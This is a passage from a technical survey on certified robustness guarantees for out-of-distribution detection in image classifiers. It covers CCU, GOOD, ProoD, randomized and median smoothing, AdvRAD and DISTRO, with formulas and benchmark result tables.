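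Programming mistakes can also make a verifier give wrong answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes a benchmark designed to expose verifiers that prove false statements. Some entries report results that are weaker than proofs. SobolBox, for example, searches by sampling, and its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound, so a guaranteed AUC computed from them would only be an estimate.

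## Training detectors that can be certified, and the results

Interval bounds prove almost nothing about ordinary networks, and tighter verifiers are slow and prove only a little more. The best guaranteed AUCs therefore come from detectors designed to be certified. The earliest of these limits the classifier's confidence with simple density models. Later methods train a network to have low interval bounds on outliers. At first they trained the whole classifier this way, and then only a small network beside it.

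### CCU

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, introduced Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), the first method with proven limits on confidence in a whole region around an OOD input. It combines two estimates:

$$p(y\,|\,x) = p(y\,|\,x,i)\;p(i\,|\,x) + \frac{1 - p(i\,|\,x)}{K}$$

Here $p(y\,|\,x,i)$ is an ordinary classifier's probability for class $y$ given that $x$ is in-distribution, and $p(i\,|\,x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is in-distribution. An OOD input is unrelated to any of the $K$ classes, so each class gets an equal share of the remaining probability, $1 - p(i\,|\,x)$.

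CCU computes $p(i\,|\,x)$ from two density models, one for ID images and one for outliers. A density model gives each point a number that is higher where the data are more concentrated. If the two densities at $x$ are $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$, then

$$p(i\,|\,x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}$$

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. During training, Meinke and Hein keep every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest ID Gaussian. Narrow Gaussians fall off faster than wide ones, so the outlier density dominates far from the data. There, $p(i\,|\,x)$ approaches 0 and the confidence approaches $1/K$. For any tolerance $\delta$, their theorem gives an explicit distance from the training images beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\delta)/K$.

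A similar argument bounds the confidence over a ball by combining the highest possible ID density in the ball with the lowest possible outlier density, even if these occur at different points. Suppose there are ten classes and inputs are single numbers, with an ID Gaussian of standard deviation 1 and an outlier Gaussian of standard deviation 2, both centred at 0. Around the input 6, the bound for a radius of 1 is 10.3%, close to the minimum of 10%. For a radius of 3, it is 99.8% because it combines the ID density at 3 with the outlier density at 9. The actual confidence between 3 and 9 never exceeds 15.8%.

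The certificate works well around images of pure noise. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times the minimum, and then attacked other detectors inside the same balls. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the attack cut outlier exposure's AUC to 0%, while CCU's stayed at 100%. CCU also nearly matched outlier exposure on unaltered images, with AUCs of 94.2% and 95.3% against CIFAR-100.

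These balls are not ℓ∞ balls, however, and the region needed to cover an ℓ∞ ball is too large for a useful bound. CCU measures distance relative to how much ID images vary in each direction, so a region wide enough to cover the ball in the least variable direction can extend up to 1,000 times as far in the most variable one. For a CIFAR image and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the region would extend 0.55 from the image in its shortest direction and up to about 550 in its longest. No two valid images are more than about 55 apart, so a region this large can easily contain ID images.

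A better conversion between distances would not make CCU work close to the data. Meinke and colleagues note that Gaussian mixtures are too weak to model complex images, so the densities cannot reliably separate a CIFAR-100 animal from a CIFAR-10 one, even without a perturbation.

### GOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues dropped the density models and trained the classifier itself to have low interval bounds on outliers. Their method, GOOD, starts from $D$, the largest upper bound on the difference between any two logits over the perturbation ball. The penalty for an outlier $z$ is

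$$L(z;\varepsilon) = \log\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

This loss term replaces the confidence penalty in outlier exposure. It is zero only if all logits are provably equal throughout the ball, which would make the confidence exactly $1/K$.

The penalty uses a logarithm because $D$ can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. A $D$ of 1,000 gives a penalty of 13.1, whereas $D^2/2$ alone would be 500,000 and would swamp the classification loss. For small $D$ the penalty is close to $D^2/2$, so training can still fine-tune bounds that are already low.

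Even with the logarithm, imposing the full penalty from the start makes the network collapse: it gives every image the same uniform probabilities and never recovers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore increase the radius and the penalty's weight slowly. The intervals are narrow at a small radius, and the network can adapt before they widen. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they start from a classifier already trained to have low confidence on unaltered outliers and train it for 900 epochs (passes through the ID training set). The radius reaches its final value at epoch 204 and the weight at epoch 298.

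Some outliers are too similar to the ID data for this penalty. The training outliers are 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains many pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the CIFAR images are removed. A network can't have low confidence everywhere around an outlier picture of a dog and high confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10, so the penalty also lowers its confidence on ID images.

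A quantile version penalises these hard cases less. In each training batch, it ranks the outliers by $L(z;\varepsilon)$ and applies that penalty only to the share $q$ with the lowest values. The others receive $L(z;0)$, which penalises confidence on the image but not on the ball around it. The GOOD80 model uses $q$ = 80%, so 102 of the 128 outliers in a batch get the full penalty and the 26 hardest get the weaker one. GOOD100 applies the full penalty to all of them.

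Bitterwolf and colleagues report these results:

| Model | ID data, OOD data | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD100 | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| GOOD100 | MNIST, EMNIST letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

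The house-number result is close to perfect. The model's mean confidence on house numbers was 91.5%, while the certified upper bound on its confidence for CIFAR-10 images averaged only 14.5%. At a radius of 0.06, twice the one used in training, the guaranteed AUC was still 82.9%.

On CIFAR-10 the two sets of scores overlap. GOOD80's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 images was 64.1%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training, and its mean certified bound on CIFAR-100 images was 64.4%. GOOD80 and GOOD100 kept much of their guarantee when the radius was tripled to 0.03, with guaranteed AUCs of 32.6% and 46.5% respectively.

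The digit classifier separated digits from unaltered letters better than any other method in the comparison, although its training included no letters. Its mean confidence on letters was 27.1%. But the mean certified upper bound on that confidence when letters are altered was 99.2%, higher than the mean confidence of 98.4% on digits, so the correct ranking could be proved for very few pairs of digits and letters. The worst-case AUC could lie anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%. Changes of 0.3 per pixel can alter a pen stroke considerably, so the worst-case AUC may be low, but the certified bounds may also be loose.

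GOOD lowers classification accuracy much less than certifying labels on ID images does. Interval training for certified labels had reached an accuracy of 85.2% on SVHN at a radius of 0.01 and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. GOOD80 reaches 90.1% on CIFAR-10, matching ordinary training with the same eight-layer architecture, so the penalty itself did not lower accuracy there.

IBP bounds get looser with depth, which rules out the deeper networks that reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. GOOD also failed to scale to more classes. When Meinke and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 with the same settings, classification accuracy stayed below 25%.

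### ProoD

Meinke and colleagues avoided both problems by certifying only part of the detector. ProoD uses the same formula as CCU, but a small neural network, the discriminator, computes $p(i\,|\,x)$ in place of the density models. The classifier's probability $p(y\,|\,x,i)$ can't exceed 1, whatever an attacker does to the image. If $u$ is a certified upper bound on $p(i\,|\,x)$ over the perturbation ball, the confidence there is at most

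$$u + \frac{1-u}{K}$$

With ten classes and a discriminator bound of 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. The bound holds even if the attacker makes the classifier assign probability 1 to a wrong label, so the classifier needs no certificate and can have any depth. The computation needed for certification doesn't grow with the number of classes.

The discriminator has five layers with weights and a single output $g(x)$, which a logistic function turns into $p(i\,|\,x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$. Its training minimises

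$$\underset{\text{ID images } x}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[-\log p(i\,|\,x)\big] \;+\; \underset{\text{outliers } z}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[-\log\big(1 - u(z)\big)\big]$$

where $u(z)$ is the bound $u$ for the ball around the outlier $z$. It comes from applying the logistic function to the IBP upper bound on $g$. The ID images enter without a ball, since ProoD does not defend against attacks on them. Meinke and colleagues found this training much more stable than GOOD's, although it too increases the radius gradually.

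They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the combined probabilities $p(y\,|\,x)$. The classifier already has low confidence on unaltered outliers. An attacker who alters an outlier may fool the classifier, but the discriminator still limits the combined confidence.

The classifier can also be trained separately and joined to the discriminator afterwards, so someone with a working classifier could add a certificate without retraining it. This barely changes the clean AUC and slightly weakens the guarantee on CIFAR-10 (44.7% instead of 46.1% against CIFAR-100). On Restricted ImageNet the guarantee falls further, from 57.5% to 50.1% against flowers.

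### The bias shift

The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to ID images and worst-case outliers, as if half of all inputs were attacks. This makes $p(i\,|\,x)$ low for many ID images. Before training the classifier, Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to $g$. The odds that an input is ID, $p(i\,|\,x)/(1 - p(i\,|\,x))$, equal $e^{g(x)}$, so the shift multiplies them by $e^\Delta$. A shift of 3 corresponds to expecting about 20 ID inputs, instead of one, for every OOD input.

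The shift improves clean detection because the discriminator is a poor detector of unaltered images. With $p(i\,|\,x)$ raised towards 1 for most inputs, the classifier determines the order of the scores. But the shift also raises the certified bounds.

Suppose there are ten classes, an OOD image has a discriminator bound of 0.2, and an ID image has $p(i\,|\,x)$ = 0.6 and a classifier probability of 0.85. Without a shift, the ID image's confidence is 0.55 and the OOD image's certified bound is 0.28, so the ID image provably ranks higher. A shift of 3 raises 0.6 to 0.968 and 0.2 to 0.834. The ID image's confidence is then 0.826, below the OOD image's bound of 0.851, so the ranking can no longer be certified. When the bounds are close to 1, even slight classifier uncertainty on an ID image can make a pair impossible to certify.

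Meinke and colleagues trained classifiers with shifts $\Delta$ from 0 to 6 and compared them on held-out images from the training outlier collection. Among those with a better clean AUC than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If no classifier beat outlier exposure, they chose the one with the best clean AUC. $\Delta$ can't be learned in training, because the loss is lower when confidence on ID images is high, so training would raise $\Delta$ until no guarantee remained.

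### Confidence far from the data

ProoD also prevents the confidence from climbing towards 100% far from the data, as it does in ordinary ReLU networks. The discriminator's last layer computes

$$g(x) = w_1 h_1(x) + \dots + w_n h_n(x) + b$$

from hidden units $h_j(x)$ that are never negative, and training forces every weight $w_j$ to be negative. An active hidden unit can therefore only lower $g$.

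When an image $x$ is multiplied by a large enough number $\beta$, the network is linear in $\beta$, and each hidden unit equals $\beta u_j + d_j$ for constants $u_j$ and $d_j$. No $u_j$ can be negative, since the unit would eventually fall below zero as $\beta$ increases. If at least one $u_j$ is positive, that unit grows without limit, so $g$ falls towards minus infinity, $p(i\,|\,x)$ goes to 0, and the probability of every class approaches $1/K$.

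The theorem needs that condition because if every hidden unit stays constant along the ray, $g$ does too, and the confidence may remain high. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by running gradient ascent on $g$ far from the origin. In all 100 directions they found, $p(i\,|\,x)$ still fell to 0. GOOD's confidence also fell to the minimum in the random directions they tried, but no theorem rules out exceptions.

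This property has little practical value on its own for images, because their pixel values are limited. Franco and colleagues note that low confidence at infinity does not necessarily mean better detection of real OOD inputs. The theorem also gives no bound for images close to the data. The discriminator's interval bounds handle that case.

### ProoD's results

For their main experiments, Meinke and colleagues took the training outliers for CIFAR from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, because 80 Million Tiny Images had been withdrawn over offensive labels. For Restricted ImageNet, they used ImageNet pictures from outside its nine animal categories. All results are for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01:

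| ID data (accuracy) | OOD data | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Discriminator alone, clean | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (94.99%) | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (94.99%) | SVHN | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 72.6% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (77.16%) | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (77.16%) | SVHN | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% | 61.0% | 58.2% |
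| Restricted ImageNet (97.25%) | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 81.5% | 76.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet (97.25%) | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet (97.25%) | Cars | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 90.7% | 86.9% |

ProoD's classification accuracy was within 0.2 points of outlier exposure's on all three ID datasets. Its clean AUC was also similar, and the largest loss in the table was 1.3 points, on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On that pair, ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 46.1% exceeds the adversarial AUCs of the retrained ATOM (21.7%) and ACET (4.0%), so ProoD is provably more robust than both.

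Still, a worst-case AUC of about 46% means that an attacker with this small budget can make most CIFAR-100 images outscore a typical CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-100 classifier does far worse. Its guaranteed AUCs are close to its adversarial AUCs, so they are low because the detector is weak, not because the bound is loose.

Meinke and colleagues believe that the Restricted ImageNet results were the first worst-case OOD guarantees on high-resolution images. The guarantees are higher than on CIFAR, probably because the task is easier, as cars and aircraft look nothing like animals. Flowers are harder to detect because some of the ID classes are insects, which people often photograph on flowers.

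The guarantees weaken only moderately at a radius of 8/255, about three times the training radius. The guaranteed AUC at 8/255 was 39.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 42.8% for Restricted ImageNet against flowers.

The discriminator alone always has a guaranteed AUC at least as high as ProoD's. By the formula, an ID image's confidence is also at most $p(i\,|\,x) + (1 - p(i\,|\,x))/K$. If that confidence exceeds an OOD image's certified bound, then the ID image's $p(i\,|\,x)$ must exceed the discriminator's bound for the OOD image. The discriminator therefore certifies every pair that ProoD certifies.

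The reverse fails when the classifier is unsure about an ID image, which happens often with 100 classes. This is probably why the guaranteed AUC drops so much on CIFAR-100, from 52.1% to 17.3%. The shift of 5 contributes, but the guaranteed AUC still dropped from 50.3% to 23.1% with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, where the chosen shift was only 1.

### Why the bounds are nearly tight

ProoD's guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by less than one point in every row of the table, even though IBP is the crudest verifier available. The training loss penalises the interval bound on $g$, which is the true maximum plus some slack, so the discriminator learns weights that keep the slack small. The discriminator also has few layers in which slack could build up, and only one output to bound.

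The other approximation replaces the classifier's probability with 1. This lowers the guaranteed AUC only slightly, because an attacker can push an ordinary classifier close to certainty. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a perfect verifier could raise ProoD's guaranteed AUC by at most 0.7 points.

The approximation makes the guarantee much looser when the classifier itself resists attacks. Meinke and colleagues joined their discriminator to a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand perturbations of ID images. The combination had an adversarial AUC of 75.6% against CIFAR-100 but a guaranteed AUC of only 14.3%. The certificate does not account for the classifier's own robustness, and a tighter bound on the discriminator would not change that. Such a classifier also tends to be less confident on ID images, which lowers the guaranteed AUC further.

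For ordinary classifiers, improving the guarantee requires a better discriminator. The present one separates CIFAR-10 from unaltered CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 62.9%, and the full detector's guarantee cannot exceed the discriminator's own guarantee of 57.1%. Making the discriminator bigger doesn't seem to help. Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures with five to eight layers, using shorter training, and found no relation between size and guaranteed AUC. A substantial gain would probably require a different kind of network or a different way of training it.

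### The trade-off between clean and guaranteed AUC

GOOD's quantile shows the trade-off most directly. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Bitterwolf and colleagues found:

| Share of outliers with the full penalty | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
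| 60% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Going from 0% to 80% raises guaranteed AUC by 42.3 points and lowers clean AUC by 7.3. The last step, from 95% to 100%, raises guaranteed AUC by only 3.4 points and lowers clean AUC by 10.3. This step adds the outliers most similar to CIFAR-10 images, and the network can satisfy the penalty on them only by becoming less confident on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 the best compromise.

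ProoD gives a better bargain. To compare it with GOOD's released models on equal terms, Meinke and colleagues also trained it with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images:

| Detector | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 96.0% | 41.9% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | none (not a classifier) | 67.4% | 61.0% |

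ProoD matches GOOD80's guarantee while detecting unaltered images about as well as outlier exposure. The 0.6-point difference between the two guarantees is too small to matter, since ProoD's had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five training runs. With OpenImages as the outliers, the guarantees were again similar (47.1% for GOOD80 and 46.1% for ProoD), but ProoD had a higher clean AUC (89.8%, compared with 76.7% for GOOD80).

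Switching the outliers from OpenImages to Tiny Images raised ProoD's clean AUC by 6.2 points and lowered its guaranteed AUC by 4.2 points. Comparisons between methods therefore need the same outlier collection, and the 42.3% that Bitterwolf and colleagues report for GOOD80 is not directly comparable with ProoD's 46.1%.

None of these detectors combines a clean AUC above 90% with a guaranteed AUC above 50% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. This is probably because the networks can capture little of the difference between similar classes in features that stay stable under perturbation. The images themselves don't seem to impose the limit, since a change of 0.01 per pixel is hardly visible and a person could tell nearly all altered CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 classes as easily as before. On SVHN, where the outliers look nothing like the ID data, GOOD100 had both AUCs above 98%.

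### Later work

The values for GOOD date from 2020 and those for ProoD from 2021. A limited search of papers from 2024 to 2026 found no better guaranteed AUCs for ℓ∞. The most recent ones found are from 2023, when Franco and colleagues added their denoiser to ProoD. They kept the original discriminator, so the guarantee hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 37.53% over their OOD datasets, compared with 37.67% for ProoD.

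In their 2024 survey, Karunanayake and colleagues name GOOD and ProoD as certifiably robust methods. More recent defences, such as AROS and ROSS (by Stoica and colleagues), rely on attacks to test their robustness.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) approximates the whole set of inputs that a detector accepts, from inside and from outside, instead of bounding the score around one image at a time. Any input outside the outer approximation is certified as an outlier, and any input inside the inner one is certified as accepted. A perturbation ball that lies entirely outside the outer approximation would be safe from attack.

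The demonstration used a small network with two input values. On an ordinary processor, the method took 6.9 seconds to find an inner region about 0.9 times the size of the accepted set and 2.9 seconds to find an outer region about 1.1 times its size. An earlier tool, INVPROP, took 12 seconds on a graphics card to find an outer region 1.14 times the set's size. Neither result includes an AUC, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so it is not yet known whether the approach can certify an image detector.

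## Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds and the tighter verifiers work from the network's weights, so they become loose or slow as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy and uses the average as the score. Whatever the network, this average can't change quickly as the image changes, which gives a certified upper bound on the average score for all images within a given ℓ2 distance of the original.

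In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for class labels. They applied it to full-resolution ImageNet, where no other certified defence had worked.

### How averaging limits the score

Take any detection score $S$ between 0 and 1, such as confidence. The smoothed score is

$$\bar S(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[S(x + \eta)]$$

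where $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. If an OOD image $z$ has a smoothed score of $p$, then every image $z'$ within an ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of it satisfies

$$\bar S(z') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

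For example, let $p = 0.30$, $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\varepsilon = 0.06$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.30)$ is about −0.524, adding $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$ gives −0.024, and $\Phi(-0.024)$ is about 0.49. No attack within distance $\varepsilon$ can raise the smoothed score above about 0.49.

The formula comes from the detector whose average rises fastest. This detector scores 1 on everything beyond a flat boundary and 0 on everything before it, with 30% of the noise cloud around $z$ beyond the boundary. Moving $z$ half a standard deviation straight towards the boundary raises that share to 49%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no other detector with the same starting average can have its average rise more over the same distance. The bound is therefore the best possible if we know only $p$.

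*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this bound for scores with any fixed range. With ten classes, confidence is never below 0.1, and using this lowers the bound in the example from 0.49 to 0.46. The paper also gives a tighter bound that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. For example, if at most 1% of the noisy copies score above 0.4, the smoothed score can't exceed 0.42 within the same distance. The experiments tested only lower bounds, which guarantee that a confident prediction stays confident, but the theorems include the upper bounds that OOD detection needs.

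The basic formula also makes the guaranteed AUC easy to compute. An ID image $x$ provably outscores every perturbed version of $z$ if

$$\Phi^{-1}(\bar S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar S(z)) > \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

One set of noisy copies therefore gives the guaranteed AUC at every radius, while IBP needs a new calculation for each. If the attacker can also perturb the ID image, the gap must exceed $2\varepsilon/\sigma$.

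### The certificate covers only the smoothed detector

The bound applies only to the smoothed score $\bar S$. The original score $S$ might assign $z$ a confidence of 99% even if its average confidence on the noisy copies is 30%. A valid guaranteed AUC must therefore use smoothed scores for the ID images as well, and anyone relying on it must deploy the smoothed detector.

More noise makes $\varepsilon/\sigma$ smaller, which tightens the bound for a given $p$, but it also hides the content of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy still fell from 83% at $\sigma$ = 0.12 to 66% at 0.50 and 47% at 1.00. For detection, noise can erase the features that distinguish OOD from ID images, or make every image look unfamiliar.

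### Sampling error

Nobody can compute $\bar S$ exactly for a neural network, so in practice we average over a finite number of noisy copies and allow for the error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average of a score between 0 and 1 exceeds the average over $n$ copies by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 0.001 and 10,000 copies, this margin is 0.019. A measured average of 0.30 then becomes an upper limit of 0.319, and the certified bound rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

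With this $\alpha$, up to one bound in 1,000 may fail on average, and we don't know which. Each of the $N$ OOD images appears in a share $1/N$ of the pairs, so one false bound can inflate the guaranteed AUC by at most $1/N$. For 10,000 images with independent noise, the probability that at most 21 bounds fail is above 99.9%, and subtracting 0.21 percentage points from the AUC covers these failures. For 1,000 images, the limit is 5 failures and the correction is 0.5 points. The ID scores are estimates too, so they need lower confidence limits and a similar correction.

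Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for certified classification accuracy. For 10,000 images and the same probabilities, their formula subtracts at most 0.24 points. Alternatively, setting $\alpha$ = 0.0000001 for each bound makes all 10,000 hold together with probability 99.9%, and increases the margin on each average only from 0.019 to 0.028. The uncertainty comes from the noise drawn during certification, and a bound that holds is valid for every attack within the ball.

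Sampling also limits the radius. When a smoothed classifier chooses a label by majority vote, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is now a lower confidence limit on the winning share of votes. Even if all $n$ votes agree, $p$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. With 100,000 votes, the radius can't exceed about 3.8$\sigma$. At $\sigma$ = 0.12 that is 0.46, which is why the classifier with this noise level had a certified accuracy of zero at radius 0.5.

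Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images would take about three and a half days on one graphics card. A deployed detector can't spend 15 seconds on every image, but if it averages only 100 copies, its margin of error is 0.19 at the same reliability. Its score can therefore be well above a certified bound that is valid for the exact average.

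*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids running the network repeatedly. It computes the logits once, uses them to approximate the distribution of the smoothed classifier's output, and samples from that distribution. This is much faster, but the resulting bound relies on the approximation being accurate. Applied to a detector, the method would give a proven AUC bound only if the approximation error were also bounded.

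### Medians for unbounded scores

Many detection scores, including logits and distances between features, have no fixed maximum. A few extreme values can then change an average by any amount, so the formula for scores between 0 and 1 doesn't apply. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) solved this problem by replacing the mean with the median. They applied the method to object detection, in which a network draws boxes around objects in a picture, but it works for any numerical output.

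The median of the noisy scores around a perturbed image can't exceed the $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantile of the noisy scores around the original image. For $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ is about 0.69, so the certified upper bound is the 69th percentile.

Let $q$ be the 69th percentile of the noisy copies' scores, so that 31% of the copies score above $q$. This share is an average of zeros and ones, so the earlier formula applies to it. A move of half a standard deviation can raise the share to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.31) + 0.5)$, or 50%, so the median stays at or below $q$.

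The bound is tighter when the noisy scores cluster more closely. If they follow a standard normal distribution, the median can rise by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, while a bound on the mean is infinite because the score has no upper limit. The median also suits the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing a positive score by its logarithm can change which of two images has the higher mean score, but not which has the higher median.

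A finite sample again requires a margin. With 10,000 copies and $\alpha$ = 0.001, the bound is roughly the 7,060th lowest score instead of the 6,915th. With 25 copies, the number ROSS uses, the bound would have to be the highest score.

### Certifying accept-or-reject decisions

Certifying a decision at one threshold is a special case of median smoothing, because the median score is below a threshold exactly when most noisy copies score below it. If 90% of the noisy copies score below the threshold at $\sigma$ = 0.12, the majority decision to reject stays the same for any perturbation of size less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, or about 0.15.

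Kopetzki and colleagues certified decisions of this kind for Dirichlet models. These networks output one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class, and together the numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the total $\alpha_0$, which works like a count of supporting examples. Outputs of (100, 100) and (1, 1) both give two classes equal probability, but the first indicates a familiar image that fits both classes, while the second indicates an unfamiliar image.

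Confidence is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Kopetzki and colleagues therefore argue that certificates on softmax confidence, such as those of GOOD and CCU, capture only the uncertainty that comes from overlapping classes. They measured unfamiliarity by the total, by the spread of the distribution (its differential entropy) and by mutual information.

The two training methods may explain why PostNet's correct decisions could be certified far more often on OOD images than on ID images, while the reverse was true for PriorNet. PostNet estimates the density of ID data, and a noisy ID image probably lies where that density is low. PriorNet learns from a particular set of OOD images, which may not teach it to reject noisy house numbers.

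More recent work has extended smoothing to other statements about uncertainty:

- *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) treats "uncertain" as an additional class and certifies that a perturbation can't cause a confident prediction of a different class. Its OOD test showed CIFAR-100 telephones and keyboards to a CIFAR-10 classifier and counted how often "uncertain" came first or second in the vote.
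- *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses smoothing to certify how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy under attack.

### A certified AUC for industrial inspection

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) computes a certified AUC at fixed ℓ2 radii. Its detector, AdvRAD, detects defects in photographs of products and materials. It uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise only from photographs without defects. AdvRAD adds noise to a new photograph, reconstructs it with the model and uses the reconstruction error as an anomaly score. A scratch disappears in the reconstruction, so the error there is large.

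For every threshold, the method certifies which images stay on the correct side of it within the radius, and it builds an ROC curve from those certified rates. If the false positives include every normal image without a certificate, the area under the curve is a lower bound even when the attacker changes both normal and defective images. Some of the results:

| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
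|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5% | 47.3% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Wood | 0.25 | 96.0% | 88.6% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

The bottles show most clearly how noise harms detection. Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.125 to 0.25 lowers their AUC from 99.9% to 66.5% before any attack, because the noise covers the defects. In all four product categories tested, the certified AUC is zero whenever the radius is at least 1.6$\sigma$ and above zero at 0.8$\sigma$ or less. The zeros probably come from sampling. About 100 noisy copies per image would produce this pattern, since even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies only 1.5$\sigma$.

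The theorem behind these figures incorrectly concludes that the average score of the noisy copies exceeds a threshold whenever most of their scores do. For example, if 60% of the copies score 1.1 and 40% score 0, most exceed a threshold of 1, but the average is only 0.66. The conclusion is true of the median, so the method would be sound for a detector that uses the median score. The published AUCs are based on mean scores and might change once the error is corrected.

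### DISTRO

Franco and colleagues said they wanted an ℓ2 certificate for any OOD detector, without special training. Their detector, DISTRO, is ProoD with a denoiser in front of its classifier. DISTRO adds noise to the image once, removes it in a single step with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier, while the discriminator still receives the original image.

The denoiser greatly improves robustness on ID images. These are the CIFAR-10 classification accuracies:

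| Model | Clean | Attacked, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | Attacked, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Certified with $\sigma$ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | 95.5% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| Outlier exposure with denoiser | 95.6% | 73.0% | 24.1% | 82.3% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 73.3% | 27.1% | 82.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the denoiser, since outlier exposure with the same denoiser does almost as well. The last column counts every correct image with a certified radius above zero, so it does not measure accuracy at any particular radius.

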